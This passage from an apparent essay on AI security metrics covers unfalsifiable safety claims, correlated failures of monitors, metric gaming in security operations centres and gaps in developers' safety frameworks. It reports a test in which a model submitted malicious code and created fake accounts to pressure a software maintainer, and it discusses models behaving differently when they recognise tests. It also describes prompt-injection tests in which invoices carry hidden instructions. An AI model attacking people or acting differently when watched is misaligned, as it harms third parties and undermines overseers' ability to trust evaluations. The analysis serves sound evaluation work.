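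Most of the studies found only correlations, so they could not show that a measure caused the better results. Eleven of the 18 came from industry and often gave few details of their methods. Researchers also tended to study what they could scan from outside, so the review contains little about internal controls.

None of the 18 studies covers attacks on AI models, and there seems to be no comparable evidence on them yet. An insurer could start collecting it by testing its customers' AI systems at the start of each year and comparing the results with their claims at the end. If 4% of customers with poor results had a loss, compared with 2% of those with good results, the insurer would need about 1,140 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to compare companies of similar size and attractiveness to attackers, because both can affect losses.

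### Claims that no evidence could disprove

Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack proves a system is insecure, but no amount of data can prove a system is secure, because an attack may still come. So nobody can disprove a claim that some safeguard is necessary. For example, Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one.

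He argues that this makes lists of safeguards keep growing, because a new attack is a reason to add a safeguard, but people never accept years without attacks as a reason to remove one. An AI dashboard could grow the same way, gaining an indicator after every incident until nobody reads it.

The weaker claim that a safeguard "improves security" is also hard to test. If companies with and without it have equally few losses, its supporters can reply that it is a backup that hasn't been needed yet, that attackers had easier options, or that the attack is too rare for a difference to show. Herley's example is an attack that affects one user in a million each year. Researchers would have to follow about 10 million users with the safeguard and 10 million without it for nearly five years to have an 80% chance of detecting that it halves this rate.

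His partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference. The claim "Our filter makes the assistant secure" is impossible to disprove. The bank could instead make a prediction that a test could prove wrong, such as that when testers send 200 new invoices with hidden instructions, the assistant will pay fewer than 10 with the filter on and more than 30 with it off. Passing this test would show only that the filter stops test invoices. The bank would need separate evidence that the filter also reduces customers' losses.

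The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) proposes measuring cybersecurity mainly by harm, including financial losses, disruption and physical damage, instead of by internal properties such as the number of vulnerabilities found. Measuring harm directly removes the need to show that an indicator predicts it. This works well for the bank's refunds, which are frequent and can be measured in money, but not for a disaster that has never happened.

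### Disasters too rare to count

The American aviation limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate below that limit with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure. One system running day and night would need about 342,000 years to accumulate those hours.

A widely used AI model could accumulate three billion hours in just 125 days if a million copies ran continuously. However, the calculation assumes that each hour is an independent test, and copies of one model share the same weaknesses. An attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others. A million hours without a successful attack on these copies are therefore much weaker evidence of security than a million such hours from unrelated systems. The developer may also replace the model before the 125 days are over.

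The aviation limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would be too lax for a million copies of an AI system running continuously. Together they would run for almost 8.8 billion hours a year, so the limit would allow nearly nine catastrophes a year. A limit for AI would have to apply to all copies together.

Small incidents are weak evidence about the risk of large ones. Suppose two developers have each had 1,000 incidents, and an ordinary incident causes an average loss of £250 at both. At the second developer only, each incident also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing £1 billion of damage. There is about a 90% chance that this hasn't happened yet, in which case the two records look the same. Yet the second developer's expected loss per incident is about £100,250, roughly 400 times the first's.

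Aviation and nuclear engineers estimate how likely a disaster is before one happens. Campos and colleagues describe how these industries use event trees, which follow the consequences of a first failure, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Engineers can then combine the probabilities of each step. For example, if an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail in the same hour, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given hour, the chance of an accident in that hour is 1 in a billion.

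Attack indicators could supply some of these numbers for AI, such as how often a jailbreak succeeds or a monitor misses it, but the safeguards may not fail independently. If 1% of the first safeguard's failures also disable the other two, the probability of an accident is at least 1 in 100,000, about ten thousand times higher than if they failed independently. This could easily happen if a developer uses the same model to answer users, check the answers and review the alerts, because one well-written prompt might mislead it in all three roles. Testers should therefore attack the safeguards together as well as separately, though even then they can't show that a combined failure is as rare as one in a billion.

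### Attacks by the model itself

Some dangerous events don't involve an attack on an AI system. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and safeguards against hacking were turned off, so the test doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

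In this incident, the AI system attacked a person who maintained ordinary software, so no count of attacks on AI systems would include it. A prompt-injection detector would have had nothing to detect unless someone had planted an instruction, and an attack success rate measures only what outsiders can make a model do. A broader incident register, such as one that uses NIST's definition, could include the incident under unintended actions.

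The institute also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower its attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8%. If a later version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%, although its behaviour outside tests may not have changed.

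Attack indicators also leave out criminals who get a model's help with fraud through requests its rules allow. The indicators are most relevant to AI risk when a disaster would require an attack on the model, such as stealing its weights or jailbreaking it to get instructions for a weapon. A low number of attacks is not reassuring about disasters that could happen without one.

### When an indicator becomes a target

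Even a good indicator can become misleading once people's jobs or bonuses depend on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports how this happens in security operations centres (SOCs), as described by Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). If managers judge analysts by how many alerts they process or how quickly they close them, analysts have a reason to dismiss alerts as false instead of investigating them. If 92 of 100 alerts are false, an analyst who closes all of them unread will be very fast and right 92% of the time, but will miss every attack.

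Counting detection rules encourages staff to write many poor ones, which produce more false alarms. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* reports Chismon's warning that using log volume as a metric may shorten the time a company can keep useful logs. Shorter retention matters most for data poisoning.

Managers can also improve a figure by changing what it includes. The insurer with 12 incidents in a quarter could report 3 by counting only those in which files left the company. A team with a target for fewer alerts could make its detector less sensitive, and this would look like a success on a dashboard that showed only the number of alerts. Liu made PIGuard less sensitive, and it then missed nearly all the planted instructions.

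Chismon recommends reporting only how quickly the centre detects and responds to attacks. He says managers may track other numbers, such as alerts processed, to see how the centre is doing from week to week, but shouldn't report them to others. Attacks that get inside should be very rare, so he recommends measuring detection and response times in exercises. A red team is more realistic because it attacks in secret, while a purple team works openly with the defenders, which saves time and lets it test more routes of attack.

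This seems right for judging whether a centre works, but people can manipulate detection times too. Google Cloud warns that attackers benefit if managers treat the time to detect as the time to deal with an alert and then press analysts to shorten it. Analysts may also learn to recognise the exercises. A board that sees only detection times wouldn't know if attempts had tripled, so it still needs risk indicators, preferably ones that analysts can't influence.

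Another remedy is to pair measures so that cheating on one makes the other worse. Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* argues that a metric is useful only alongside a related one, and gives the example of detection accuracy and time to detect. The bank could pair the time analysts take to close alerts with the share of closed alerts that a second reviewer reopens. Analysts who closed every alert unread would do well on the first measure but badly on the second. But some changes improve both measures in a pair. If the bank stopped logging its most complicated tool, it would record fewer incidents and resolve them faster, because the hard cases would be missing from the data.

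Such changes are easier to notice when outsiders collect the data, as long as they are allowed to examine the right things. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, in its May 2025 framework, promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that limit, a reviewer could confirm that the company ran its tests on schedule without assessing the quality of the tests.

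Fixed definitions prevent a team from redefining incidents when the numbers are bad, but they become outdated. A definition of "compromise" from 2023 might not cover a false note in an assistant's memory. When an organisation has to change a definition, it can report the figure under both versions for a year, so readers can see how much of the change in the figure came from the new definition.

### Traffic lights and rankings

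Boards often receive indicators as traffic lights. Suppose the bank shows its attack success rate as green below 1%, amber from 1% to 5% and red above 5%. A rise from 1.1% to 4.9% leaves the light amber, even though attacks succeed more than four times as often. In a test of 200 invoices, a change from 10 successes to 11 turns the light red, but that difference is almost certainly due to chance.

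Combining several lights into one loses more information. If nine indicators are green and the one for the refund tool is red, the average will look fine. Showing the worst colour avoids this, but with ten indicators, one will often be red by chance. The bank would do better to show each indicator's value, uncertainty and limit, and use colour only to mark values that need a decision.

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, scores that combined many indicators often predicted losses better than individual settings did. Such a score may be enough for an insurer that only wants to set a price, but an engineer can't tell from it what to repair.

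Rankings of companies also depend on the weights. Stelling and colleagues scored developers' safety frameworks in four areas and gave each area equal weight:

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |

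A difference of one percentage point in such a ranking means very little. If governance were excluded from the score, OpenAI would be ahead of Anthropic, at 33% to 29%. If the treatment of risks counted double, Google DeepMind would narrowly overtake Meta. A separate assessment by AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, partly because it considered more than the published frameworks.

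Comparing companies by their actual incidents and losses would be more informative, but companies rarely share this data. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues propose cryptographic methods that let a group of organisations calculate joint figures without revealing their individual ones. Ten banks could learn their average compromise rate, and each could see whether its own was higher. But the methods can't correct inaccurate inputs. A bank that detects few of its compromises would lower the average and appear safer than the others, so the group would also need common definitions and an estimate of each member's detection rate.

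### What developers have committed to measure

Stelling and colleagues' assessment shows how far developers are from using indicators as Campos and colleagues propose. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of the 12 companies' commitments on each criterion would score 51%.

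That imaginary company would score only 28% on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy good governance from banks or airlines, whereas good methods for measuring the risk from advanced AI may not exist yet. This makes the lack of numerical thresholds somewhat more understandable.

Some frameworks contain numbers, but these mostly describe how bad an outcome would be. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither sets a maximum acceptable probability for such outcomes. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes in risk, such as more capable attackers. Google DeepMind came closest to a measurable standard for protecting its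 models from theft, because it linked its models' capabilities to RAND's security levels.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk-management standards and found similar gaps. The thresholds tended to be qualitative and only implicitly tied to likelihood and severity. It was also unclear whether the same level represented the same risk for different dangers, such as biological weapons and automated AI research. A board that saw "level 4" next to both might wrongly assume that they were equally serious.

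Some thresholds have become vaguer or been removed. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. The next version mentioned only a substantial acceleration from historical rates. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. The timing doesn't prove that Grok 4's results prompted the removal, but it shows why outsiders may want companies to explain such changes. In February 2026, after the period the assessment covers, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained the change at length.

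These scores measure what companies have promised in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. A company with good internal thresholds could score badly because it keeps them private, while one that makes strong promises might ignore them. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results.

Developers have several reasons for avoiding numbers. Cohere excluded some dangers from its framework because it considered the research on their likelihood too immature. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory, so it sets no acceptable level of risk for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Detailed promises may also expose a company to lawsuits.

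The immaturity of the science is a strong reason not to set a numerical limit on the probability of a disaster. A developer that promised to keep it below 1% a year could hardly test whether it had succeeded, and the figure might give outsiders unjustified confidence. The worry about competitors is also reasonable, but it supports common rules better than vague ones. If each company may relax its safeguards because another has done so, as some frameworks allow, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

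The scientific argument is much weaker for safeguards. Developers already publish attack success rates for new models, so they could also commit to a maximum. They would have to specify the attacker, since a stronger one can raise the rate several times over, as happened with Fable 5.1. For example, a developer could promise not to release a model if outside testers, given 40 expert hours and 100 attempts per scenario, succeed in more than 5% of scenarios. Anyone with access to the test results could see whether the developer had kept its promise, though that wouldn't establish how likely a disaster is.
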